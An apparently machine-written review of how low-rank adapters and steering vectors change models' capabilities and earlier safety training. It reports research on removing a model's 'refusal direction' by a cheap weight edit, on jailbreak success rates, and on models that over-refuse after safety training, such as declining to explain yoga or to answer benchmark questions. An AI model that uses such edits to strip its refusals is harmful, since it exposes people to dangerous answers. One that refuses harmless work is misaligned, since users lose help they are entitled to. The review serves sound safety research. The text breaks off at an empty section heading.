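# Side effects of low-cost alignment edits on a model's capabilities and earlier safety training

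## Cheap alignment edits and what they might damage

A large language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which it acquires in training. An alignment edit changes how a trained model behaves, for example how readily it refuses requests, how honest it is or what tone it takes, without aiming to teach it new knowledge. Since about 2021, researchers have developed ways to make such edits at a small fraction of the usual cost. They disagree about the side effects, which are changes in any behaviour the developer did not set out to change.

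Typically, a developer has a finished model that works well except for one trait, such as flattering people, refusing harmless questions or answering dangerous ones. Retraining it from scratch would cost too much, and the developer may have downloaded an open-weight model such as Llama or Qwen rather than trained its own. The developer therefore looks for a small correction and hopes it won't damage the model's knowledge, reasoning or earlier safety training.

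### Low-rank adapters

The standard way to change a finished model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. At each step, the training program compares the model's output with the answer in the example and adjusts the weights slightly to make that answer more probable. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that doing this to GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, takes 1.2 terabytes of memory, and that each tuned copy takes another 350 gigabytes of storage. The paper's alternative, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), reduced the memory to 350 gigabytes and the storage for each additional version to about 35 megabytes.

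LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a correction to them. The weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. If W is one of these, with d rows and k columns, the edited matrix is

W' = W + (α/r)BA

Here B has d rows and only r columns, while A has r rows and k columns, so their product has the same shape as W. The rank is r, and α is a constant that scales the correction. B starts at zero, so the edited model is initially identical to the original, and training changes only A and B. Afterwards the developer can add the product into W, and the model runs as fast as before. The developer can also subtract it to restore the original.

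A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for it needs 65,536 numbers each for A and B, or 131,072 in all, less than 1% of the number of weights in the original matrix. A rank-1 adapter needs 8,192.

Rank also limits what the correction can do. With r = 1, A is a single row and B a single column. Multiplying the layer's input by A gives one number, and the adapter adds B multiplied by that number to the layer's output, so it can shift the output only along B. A rank-16 adapter can combine sixteen such directions. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a model to a task needs only a few directions, and on GPT-3 a rank of one or two was enough for matrices whose full rank was as high as 12,288.

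Despite these small counts, the model can change substantially. The product BA is a full-sized matrix that can alter every one of the 16.8 million entries of W. Its low rank restricts the directions in which the weights can move, but nothing in the formula caps how far they move. That depends on α, the length of training and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. He, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran more than 3,000 experiments for *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* and found that LoRA and its variants are far more sensitive to the learning rate than to their other settings.

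LoRA reduces memory use more than it reduces computation. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for developers, cites research at Thinking Machines Lab in which well-configured LoRA matched full fine-tuning with about 67% of the compute.

### Steering vectors

Steering changes a model's behaviour without touching the weights at all. While a model reads a prompt and writes a reply, each layer passes on a long list of numbers for every token. These are the activations. Many researchers suppose that traits such as refusal or sentiment correspond to directions in the space of such lists, so that pushing the activations along a direction strengthens the trait. At a chosen layer, the developer replaces the activation h with

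h' = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α, which has nothing to do with the α of LoRA, is the steering strength. A negative α weakens the trait. With α at zero the original model is back.

To obtain v, the developer writes two sets of prompts, one that brings out the trait and one that does not, runs the model on both, and records the activations at the same layer and token position. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

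v = (mean of h over prompts with the trait) − (mean of h over prompts without it)

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes this as a widely used way to estimate a steering direction. An early version took the difference from a single pair of prompts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) introduced averaging over hundreds of varied pairs, which reduces the noise from unrelated differences between the prompts in each pair.

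Developers have to find the steering strength by trial and error, and strengths do not carry over from one model to another. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) steered towards refusal with an α of 100 in Gemma-2-9B and 2.5 in Llama-3-8B. Too much steering turns the output into gibberish, so in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) first found the widest range of strengths at which the text stayed coherent for each behaviour. Developers can also use these vectors in training. In preventative steering, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), they add the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning so that the weights do not need to learn it.

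A developer can also remove a direction. If r̂ is the direction scaled to length one, then the product r̂ · h measures how much of it the activation contains, and

h' = h − (r̂ · h)r̂

leaves an activation with none. Steering by addition pushes every token equally hard, whether or not the trait was present. Removal takes away only what it finds, and takes nothing from an activation that had no component along r̂.

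### The refusal direction

The best-known use of both operations is to control refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged activations separately over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then subtracted one average from the other at every layer and at several token positions. Of the resulting vectors, they kept the one that best switched refusal off when removed and on when added, while changing as little else as possible.

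The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but they answered many of them after the direction was removed at every layer. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues then wrote the removal into the weights, by changing each matrix that feeds the activations to

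W' = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

This correction has the form of a rank-1 adapter, with −r̂ as the column and r̂ᵀW as the row, but its values come from a formula instead of training. Adapters and steering therefore overlap. The edit cost less than $5 of computing for a model with 70 billion parameters. On a test of 159 harmful requests, it raised the share that Qwen 7B answered harmfully from 7.0% to 79.2%. For Llama-2 7B, the share rose from zero to 22.6% with the model's default system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, and reached 79.9% without that prompt.

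Arditi and colleagues presented their single direction as an existence proof, and left open whether it represents refusal or something like harm or danger. Joad and colleagues repeated the procedure for 11 kinds of prompt, including questions too vague to answer and requests beyond a model's abilities, and found clearly different directions, typically with a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean identical). Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. Removing the safety direction was more selective, nearly eliminating refusals of harmful requests while the models still declined some 30% to 50% of the vague or impossible ones. One direction does seem to control most refusal of harmful requests in these models, though refusals for other reasons have further components.

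If refusal depends on so little, a very small edit should be able to add it without disturbing anything else, as Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) argue in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*. But an edit made for some other purpose would then also need to disturb very little to weaken refusal.

### How researchers test what survives

Models learn to refuse requests during safety training, which developers carry out after the model has learned language and general skills. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) lists the common methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer. Direct preference optimisation uses similar comparisons with a simpler training procedure, and in another variant an AI system makes the comparisons. The simplest method is refusal training,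 in which the model learns from harmful requests paired with refusals. These methods can teach a model to recognise harmful requests and decline them.

To test whether the habit has survived an edit, researchers give the same prompts to the original and edited models. The simplest are direct harmful requests. HarmBench is a collection of 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images, with a procedure for scoring replies. Its main measure is the attack success rate, the share of test requests that the model answers harmfully, as judged by a classifier. Mazeika and colleagues found that, under an older scoring method, changing only the length at which replies were cut off could change the rate by up to 30%. They therefore fixed the length at 512 tokens, and rates from papers with different settings can't safely be compared.

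A model may refuse a plain request and still give way to a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get an answer that the model would otherwise refuse. Testers put the harmful request inside a role-play, say, or attach a string of characters that an algorithm has found to work. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, noticed that many supposedly successful jailbreaks produced nothing of use. One team had reported 43% success against GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but when Souly and colleagues tried it the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 forbidden prompts and scores each reply as

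score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2

with "refused" equal to 0 or 1 and the two ratings running from 0 to 1. Because the score combines willingness with ability, an edit that weakened a model's refusals and also made the model less competent could come out looking fairly safe.

Researchers also have to check for the opposite fault, over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that look harmful, because a model that refused everything would do perfectly on the tests above. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts with its original system prompt and 14% without it. A tester who changes the system prompt between the runs before and after an edit may therefore mistake the prompt's effect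 for the edit's.

Three capability benchmarks appear repeatedly. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from elementary to professional level. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems that take several steps of arithmetic. GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists score 65% on it and skilled outsiders with web access score 34%, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Many papers use only its hardest 198 questions, called GPQA Diamond.

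### Three questions that often run together

"Safe" and "free" may mean quite different things in different papers on alignment edits. It helps to ask separately whether an edit reduces the model's capabilities, whether it weakens the refusals that earlier training put in place, and whether the developer would notice either effect.

The first question is about forgetting, the loss of performance on something the model could do before. When the edit is itself safety training, researchers call this loss a safety tax. After Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama-3 70B, it scored 79.8% on MMLU, against 79.9% before, and 90.8% on GSM8K, against 91.2%. They removed refusal on purpose, so its loss was not a side effect, but the result shows that a model can lose its refusals while its scores on the usual capability tests barely change. The only consistent drop was on TruthfulQA,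 which tests for common misconceptions, where the same model fell from 61.8% to 59.5%.

Edits can also weaken some refusals and not others. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, used five steering methods to reduce over-refusal in models of up to 8 billion parameters. The models kept their general abilities and mostly kept their refusals of plain harmful requests, but they became substantially more likely to comply under jailbreaks. A developer who tested only with MMLU, GSM8K and direct harmful requests would have missed the problem.

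Goyal and Daumé reviewed what 12 earlier papers on steering had checked. Eight had looked at fluency or benchmark scores. Only two had looked at behaviour closely related to the target, one of them in part, and none had checked whether that behaviour held up under jailbreaks or similar attacks. Few developers would therefore have had a published example of such a test to follow. Steering can also affect behaviours other than capability and refusal. Ong and colleagues scored three models on 67 behaviours, from conciseness to disclosure of uncertainty, and found that steering one behaviour shifted roughly 22 to 33 others.

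### Direct and indirect evidence

Much of what researchers know about damage to safety training comes from studies of benign fine-tuning, which is further training on data with no harmful content. The best-known study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Both models became less safe.

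This applies to alignment edits only by inference. An everyday instruction set consists almost entirely of requests that get answered, so training on it teaches a model to comply, whereas refusal training teaches it to refuse. An edit to a model's tone or honesty falls somewhere between the two, and the size of the effect in one case is a poor guide to its size in another. The more modest point that safety can erode without any harmful examples in the data still applies.

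*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) comes closer to a real alignment edit. It trains a model to give harmless answers to harmless requests that the researchers reworded so that the model would initially refuse them, and examines when the new willingness spreads to harmful requests. Developers do something very similar when they train a model to stop over-refusing. The same caution applies to drawing conclusions from research on adapters and forgetting. For instance, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) trained models in programming and mathematics, which adds skills rather than changing conduct.

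### Three positions

One position is that a small enough edit changes the intended behaviour and leaves capabilities and earlier refusals almost untouched. Xue and Mirzasoleiman supply the main evidence for this on adapters. A second position, that of Goyal and Daumé and of *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), is that such edits can weaken refusals, especially under jailbreaks, while scores on standard benchmarks stay flat. A third is that the training data and the distance the model moves from its original behaviour matter more than the form of the edit. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) supports this view, since ranks from 1 to 32 produced nearly the same forgetting when the old and new tasks were sufficiently unrelated.

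These positions conflict less than they seem to, because their supporters measured different things. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested direct harmful requests and treated jailbreaks as out of scope, while Goyal and Daumé found the damage when they tested jailbreaks. Nearly all the experiments used open-weight models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, though Arditi and colleagues tested models with 70 billion. Applying the results to the much larger models that most people use is largely extrapolation.

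## The case that low-rank safety training costs almost nothing

Training a model to reason through hard problems tends to make it more likely to answer dangerous questions. Developers can then train it to refuse them, but this may remove much of the reasoning ability it has just gained. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gave this loss its name. Supporters of low-rank adapters argue that most of the loss comes from adjusting every weight in the model, and that a very small adapter can restore the refusals while leaving the reasoning nearly intact.

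### The tax under full training

Huang and colleagues worked mainly with s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had made by training Qwen-32B-Instruct on worked solutions to hard problems. That training raised average accuracy on GPQA and two sets of mathematics problems, AIME 2024 and MATH500, from 40.76% to 63.40%. It also raised the share of harmful questions that the model answered harmfully from 16.7% to 60.4%.

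They then trained all the weights on 1,000 safety examples, going through the set five times, which took about ten minutes on eight processors. They tried two datasets, DirectRefusal and SafeChain. Every DirectRefusal answer is the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal, while SafeChain answers come after a long passage of reasoning.

DirectRefusal cut the share of harmful answers to 0.8%, but average accuracy fell to 32.49%, below its level before the reasoning training. The AIME score fell from 40% to 13.33%, or from 12 of 30 problems to four. SafeChain lowered accuracy less, to an average of 56.31%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the harmful questions.

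GPQA results were similar for two other reasoning models built on the same base. Training on DirectRefusal lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score from 55.56% to 40.40% and LIMO-32B's from 49.49% to 34.85%. With SafeChain, the DeepSeek model lost only one point, but its share of harmful responses fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO lost eight points with SafeChain and became no safer. Huang and colleagues used only supervised training and warn that reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek used to align R1, might have different effects.

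*SAVeR²* (2026), which tries to avoid the tax through reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, measures it as the drop in performance on reasoning tasks. This measure doesn't distinguish a model that can no longer solve a problem from one that refuses to try. The distinction matters for DirectRefusal, since 1,000 examples with a one-line thought could well teach a model to stop writing out its reasoning.

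### Refusal training with a rank-1 adapter

Xue and Mirzasoleiman repeated the DirectRefusal training on three smaller models, which DeepSeek had made by using reasoning from R1 to train Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. They first looked at what full training had changed in the 14B model.

Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength called a singular value. A matrix's stable rank, the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of them squared, indicates roughly how many directions matter. Xue and Mirzasoleiman subtracted the original weights from the fully trained ones and found that the difference had a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. That seemed far more than refusal should need, since Arditi and colleagues had found evidence that one direction in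 the activations largely controls it. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspected that the extra changes were damaging the model's reasoning.

They therefore compared five epochs of full training (an epoch is one pass through the data) with ten epochs of training a rank-1 adapter, and tested the model after every epoch. To measure safety, they gave the model harmful requests from StrongREJECT and BeaverTails and had another model judge its responses. To measure reasoning, they used AIME 2024, GPQA and two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, and averaged the scores over eight attempts at each question.

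Full training made all three models much safer but clearly worse at reasoning. The adapter made them about as safe and kept their reasoning scores close to the originals. Small losses remained, for instance on the coding tests for the 14B model and on AIME for the 8B model, while the 7B model improved slightly. Xue and Mirzasoleiman present these results as plots rather than a table of scores, so the remaining loss is hard to measure exactly.

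They also looked for the smallest adapter that would work on the 14B model. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, or MLP, which processes each token separately. Adapting the MLP alone worked as well as adapting both. Within the MLP, the up-projection expands the activations into a larger space, the gate controls how much of each expanded value passes through, and the down-projection compresses the result. Adapting only the up-projection worked as well as adapting the whole MLP, and did better on the coding tests. Adapting only the gate or only the down-projection did worse. Adapting only the middle 16 of the model's 48 layers (17 to 32) matched adapting all 48 on AIME and GPQA and came close on coding. Earlier or later blocks of 16 layers gave worse results.

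Rank 1 gave the best combination of safety and reasoning on AIME and nearly the best on GPQA. But AIME has only 30 problems, so each one is worth over three points. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also compared each configuration by its best checkpoints, which a developer could identify only after running all the tests. And they list a single value of 16 for α, the constant that scales the adapter. If they kept it fixed as the rank changed, the multiplier α/r was 16 at rank 1 and 4 at rank 4, so the configurations also differed in how strongly the adapter was scaled. Still, the main result only requires rank 1 to be good enough, not the best choice.

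### The same comparison on chat models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman excluded jailbreaks, reasoning that defending against them usually takes further measures such as input filters and separate classifiers. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested jailbreaks in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, but on ordinary chat models rather than reasoning models. Their training set had about 4,000 jailbreak prompts of 15 kinds, each with a safe answer. They measured attack success on other collections, including the 2,210 prompts of WildJailbreak.

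The table shows their results, as percentages, for refusal training on this safety data alone. Higher is better except for WildJailbreak, where lower is better.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak success | MMLU | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 18.30 | 54.48 | 45.8 | 68.63 |
| | full | 0.05 | 9.34 | 32.6 | 66.28 |
| | LoRA | 0.45 | 53.49 | 45.6 | 68.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 40.05 | 70.43 | 71.2 | 80.94 |
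| | full | 0.05 | 67.22 | 60.4 | 79.69 |
| | LoRA | 7.80 | 69.47 | 70.2 | 81.16 |
| Mistral-7B | none | 56.70 | 56.81 | 10.0 | 40.24 |
| | full | 0.00 | 6.25 | 0.4 | 38.96 |
| | LoRA | 7.15 | 53.36 | 12.6 | 40.21 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | none | 29.55 | 75.49 | 74.8 | 81.22 |
| | full | 0.10 | 45.18 | 59.4 | 71.55 |
| | LoRA | 6.10 | 73.25 | 71.0 | 80.36 |

"Almost nothing" fairly describes the capability losses on Llama and Qwen2.5-7B, but it is generous for Mistral and the 14B model. The method worked best on Llama, where the adapter nearly eliminated successful jailbreaks and lowered the MMLU score by one point. The losses on Qwen2.5-7B were just as small, and chance alone can easily move a score by two points on a test of 500 mathematics problems. Mistral lost about three and a half points on MMLU, and its rating for open-ended conversation fell from 6.55 to 6.20 out of 10. The 14B model lost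 over two points on MMLU and nearly four on MATH-500.

Developers usually try to limit the damage from full training by mixing in ordinary instructions. When Mou and colleagues did this with 12,000 general examples, Llama's MMLU score rose to 63.41%, but WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded 15.30% of the time, hardly better than before any safety training. The adapter needed no such mixture, so developers don't have to search for the right proportions. In a separate experiment, it also held up over three successive rounds of training.

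The advantage was much smaller with direct preference optimisation (DPO). On Llama, an adapter trained this way preserved capabilities just as well but reduced the WildJailbreak success rate only to 11.15%, compared with 6.45% for full training. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 29.40% for the adapter and 15.95% for full training. The strong result came from combining adapters with refusal training, so a developer who used another safety method would probably get a weaker one.

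### Low scores without lost knowledge

Full training probably didn't wipe out most of what Llama knew, even though its MMLU score fell from 54.48% to 9.34%. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that picked letters at random would score about 25%. A score of 9% means that the model was mostly not giving a letter at all.

Mou and colleagues marked an answer as correct only if it started with the right option, so refusals counted as errors. When they read the collapsed models' outputs, they found that the models often refused harmless instructions. Llama's scores on other tests also suggest that refusals were part of the problem. Its programming score fell by only about two points in the same training run. After full DPO training on safety data, it scored 11.83% on MMLU, but its MATH-500 score was unchanged at 45.8%. It is unlikely that the model forgot history, law and biology but kept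 all its mathematics. More likely, something about the multiple-choice format now triggered refusals or other unusable replies.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman found the same problem in reasoning models. The standard software for HumanEval and MBPP writes the start of the model's answer, a sentence announcing a Python script that solves the problem. They removed this sentence because it forced the fully trained models to write code when they would otherwise often have refused. They suspect it also explains the high coding scores that earlier researchers had reported for such models. If so, those models could still program after full training but often refused to.

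Over-refusal is still a serious side effect, since a model that refuses to answer an exam question is no more useful than one that can't answer it. However, it means that some of the drop in scores the adapter prevents isn't forgetting, and simpler remedies, such as adding harmless requests with normal answers to the training data, might also prevent it. Mou and colleagues' mixed-data runs support this for MMLU but not for mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B still scored only 61.4%.

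The adapted models clearly still answer algebra questions, but neither study included a test of over-refusal, such as XSTest, to check whether they had become more likely to refuse harmless questions that contain alarming words. This is the first damage one would expect from refusal training.

### Why a low rank might protect old skills

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also offer a mathematical explanation. In place of a language model they analyse a single matrix W that turns inputs into outputs. It has an old task, which stands for reasoning, and a new one, which stands for refusal. Each task has its own correct matrix, Θ, and its own set of input directions that carry the signal. Inputs also contain faint noise in all the other directions. For either task, the average squared error is

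loss = s²‖P(W − Θ)‖² + σ²‖P⊥W‖²

where s is the size of the signal and σ that of the noise. P keeps the part of a matrix that acts on the signal directions, P⊥ keeps the part that acts on the others, and ‖·‖² adds up the squared entries. The first term is the error on the signal. The second is a penalty for responding to noise.

Training on the new task starts with W equal to a matrix that is perfect for the old one. Under full training, the loss reaches its minimum only when W equals the new task's matrix and nothing of the old one is left. The new task's noise lies partly in the directions that the old task uses, and any response there counts as an error, so training gradually removes it. The old skill is completely lost, with the loss on the old task ending at or above C, the loss of a system that outputs zero for every input.

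An adapter of rank r can't remove that much. If the new task needs r_new directions, training uses the rank to fit those first, because errors on the signal raise the loss more than responses to noise do. Only the excess rank, e = r − r_new, goes into erasing the old matrix, and it erases the e strongest directions.

The damage then depends on how widely the old skill is spread. Its intrinsic dimension, D, is the stable rank of the old task's matrix. With ten equally strong directions, D is 10, and if one direction dominates, D is close to 1. Since no direction can hold more than 1/D of the total squared strength, the theorem follows:

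loss on the old task ≤ C × e/D + a term that vanishes as the noise becomes small

A developer needs to worry less about the exact rank when the old skill is broader. Xue and Mirzasoleiman simulated old tasks with intrinsic dimensions of 118.5, 15.5 and 1.2. If the developer chooses a rank that is one too high (e = 1), the old task loses 1/118.5, or about 0.8%, of C in the first case, 6.5% in the second and 83% in the third. In the third case, no rank in the simulation worked well for both tasks. If the rank is ten too high, the old task loses up to 8.4% of C in the first case and up to 65% in the second.

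If the rank r is too low, the adapter can't represent the new task. Xue and Mirzasoleiman show that the loss on the new task is at least C × (1 − r/D_new), where D_new is that task's intrinsic dimension. A rank-1 adapter would leave at least 17% of C on a task of dimension 1.2, and at least 90% on a task of dimension 10. Low-rank training therefore works best when the new task is narrow and the old one is broad. Refusal as the new task and reasoning as the old one seem to fit, provided that refusal is in fact narrow and reasoning broad.

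### Where the theorem fits badly

Xue and Mirzasoleiman infer from the complexity of reasoning that its intrinsic dimension in a language model is high, but nobody in this debate has measured it. They checked the idea on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, where the skill to preserve was following instructions, measured by three benchmarks of reading and everyday inference. LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and usefulness. They take this as support for the theorem, since following instructions is plausibly simpler than reasoning and would have a lower intrinsic dimension.

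Mou and colleagues' results make that explanation harder to accept, because all four of their models were instruction-tuned chat models and the adapter worked on them, very well in two cases. The explanation might still hold, since their tests covered knowledge, mathematics and programming, which are broad skills even in a chat model. But the failure could equally come from the 1.5B model's small size or from training settings that suited it badly. One failed model isn't enough to tell which cause is right, and a developer with a small chat model should take the failure more seriously than the proposed explanation.

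The effects of rank don't match the theorem either. The theorem predicts that too high a rank will damage the old skill and too low a rank will leave the new one half-learned. On Llama, Mou and colleagues found slight effects in the opposite direction, with very high ranks weakening the gain in safety and very low ranks reducing capability more. On their 14B model they had to raise the rank to 16 to get the best result, whereas Xue and Mirzasoleiman needed only rank 1 on a model of the same size. The two groups used different safety data, and covering 15 kinds of jailbreak may take more directions than covering plain harmful requests. That would fit the idea that a broader new task needs a higher rank, but it would also mean that rank 1 is enough only for the easiest form of safety training.

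The theorem also describes training that has converged, while real safety training stops after a few epochs. In Xue and Mirzasoleiman's equations, gradient descent learns or erases along a direction at a speed that depends on the squared size of the input in that direction. If the new task's signal is ten times as strong as its noise, full training erases the old task about a hundred times more slowly than it learns the new one, so a developer who stopped once the new task was learned would lose little of the old one. The theorem therefore gives a reason why full training could eventually destroy an old skill, but it does not explain why reasoning had already suffered after five epochs.

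### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

The proof requires the signal directions of the two tasks to be orthogonal, meaning they have no component in common. This is a strong assumption for reasoning and refusal, because a model presumably uses some of the same chemistry knowledge to refuse a request for a poison as it does to answer an exam question.

Mou and colleagues argue that adapters keep safety separate from the model's existing abilities. In their tests, the adapter harmed those abilities less than full training did, even though it changed the weights more in most layers. To explain this, they took the eight strongest input directions of the original matrix and the eight strongest of the change to it, and computed the cosine similarity between every pair. In the matrices with the most overlap, the highest similarity was typically below 0.1 for adapters and generally above 0.4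 for full training. They concluded that the adapter puts safety into a subspace (a limited set of directions) nearly orthogonal to the one that carries the existing abilities.

The adapters' overlap of below 0.1 is close to what unrelated directions would give by chance. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, which is typical for models of this size, two random directions have a cosine similarity of around 0.016, and the highest of 64 such values would be about 0.04. The high overlap under full training therefore calls for an explanation more than the adapters' low overlap does. The eight directions compared are also a tiny part of the matrix, and the thousands that remain carry abilities too. Mou and colleagues' derivation requires the original matrix to give zero output for any input along the adapter's directions, and low overlap with the matrix's eight strongest directions can't guarantee that.

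A more direct measurement in the same paper supports them better. They ran 400 harmless and jailbreak prompts through the models and recorded how far each layer's activations moved from the original model's. Compared with full refusal training, the adapter moved activations less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks. A developer would want this pattern, and it does not depend on any claim about the geometry of the weights.

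Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a separate safety subspace and did not find one. They studied five Llama and Qwen models of about 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's and took the strongest directions of the difference as candidates for a safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the resulting weight change that lay in those directions.

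The directions mattered for both harmful training and mathematics, which would not be expected if they were specific to safety. With the top quarter of the directions kept, Llama-3.2-1B's score on GSM8K rose from 13% to 21%, compared with 16% or 17% for randomly chosen directions. Its harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 2.80 to 3.29, compared with 3.05 to 3.11 for random ones. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training has a large effect in these directions. On Llama-2-7B, however, the directions did favour harmful training. Keeping the top quarter gave a harmfulness of 2.34, compared with 1.91 for random directions, while the GSM8K scores were 24% and 23%.

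Two further experiments support their conclusion. In one, they trained on mathematics with 20% harmful examples mixed in, then removed the candidate directions from the result. Harmfulness fell, but so did the mathematics score. In the other, they compared activations from different prompts. The activations for mathematics problems and harmful requests shared more of their main directions than expected by chance, and some harmful sets overlapped more with the mathematics problems than with another harmful set. This comparison is the evidence most relevant to Xue and Mirzasoleiman's assumption, and it suggests that the assumption is false as stated.

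The conflict with Mou and colleagues is less direct than the two papers' titles suggest. Ponkshe and colleagues compared one full fine-tuning run with another and asked whether any region of the weights holds only safety. Mou and colleagues compared an adapter with the original weights. An adapter could avoid the strongest directions of the original model even if no region is reserved for safety. Ponkshe and colleagues say their result is compatible with the success of steering, because a single direction can control refusal in one particular model without being exclusive to safety or stable under later training. Their work does rule out, at least for linear subspaces in these small models, the idea that safety and capability occupy separate parts of the model and so can't interfere with each other.

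An adapter that stayed orthogonal to the original weights could still do harm. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found that adapters often introduce strong new directions almost orthogonal to every direction of the original matrix, and that these cause forgetting. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics, scaling the strongest such direction in each matrix down to 30% of its size undid a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Their adapters taught mathematics, programming and other skills rather than refusals, so the size of the effect may differ in safety training.

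Xue and Mirzasoleiman also tested the rule, with mixed results. In their 14B model, the adapter overlapped less with the original weights than full training did, but sometimes only slightly. They then took a finished adapter and removed everything that lay in the original matrix's 64 strongest input and output directions. This reduced safety, and they had to scale up what was left to recover it. The resulting trade-off between safety and reasoning was better than the plain adapter's on AIME and GPQA, slightly better on one coding test and slightly worse on the other. If orthogonality were the main reason adapters preserve reasoning, enforcing it should have helped more consistently.

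### Other explanations for the gap

The experimental results could hold even if both explanations for them are wrong. A more practical worry is that the comparison may have been unfair to full training. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used a learning rate of 0.00005 for both full training and adapters, and Huang and colleagues used the same rate for full training. Mou and colleagues report that full training causes catastrophic forgetting when the learning rate is too high, whereas adapters learn slowly when it is too low. They therefore used 0.00001 for adapters and 0.000001 for full refusal training, which is one fiftieth of the rate in the other two studies. The models and data differ, so a rate that suits one study may not suit another. Even so, some of the capability loss in the reasoning models may come from large training steps rather than from the number of weights changed.

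Mou and colleagues' comparison has a different weakness, because their adapters usually didn't make models as safe as full training did. On Qwen2.5-7B, for example, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 7.80% of the time with the adapter and 0.05% with full training. If they had stopped full training at 7.80%, the model might have kept more of its mathematical ability. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's plots partly answer this objection, because they show every epoch of full training, and the adapter still did better.

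The safety data may matter as much as the adapter. Huang and colleagues suggested that SafeChain did so little harm to the DeepSeek model's reasoning because its text came from a larger DeepSeek model and resembled what the smaller one would have written. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) builds on this idea by rewriting existing safety examples to match the target model's style. This improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% compared with ordinary fine-tuning on DirectRefusal, while maintaining safety. The models lost more reasoning ability the further the data was from their usual output. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model generate its own safety examples, which also gave good combinations of safety and reasoning on Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 distilled models.

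A developer can thus reduce the tax without relying on a low rank. This weakens the claim that changing all the weights causes the loss, though adapters still take little compute to train and can be combined with better data. To test that claim, someone would need to train full models and adapters on the same well-matched data, with a separately tuned learning rate for each, and compare them at equal levels of safety. The models should include some as large as the 32B ones in which Huang and colleagues found the tax, since the two adapter studies stopped at 14B. The tests should also include jailbreaks on reasoning models, which neither study tried.

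## The case that steering leaves knowledge and reasoning intact

Steering is easy to undo, and its supporters also claim that a well-chosen direction at moderate strength changes one trait without affecting knowledge or reasoning, even while the vector is on. The usual reason, given by Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, is that a vector at a single layer disturbs the model very little.

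### Scores that hardly move

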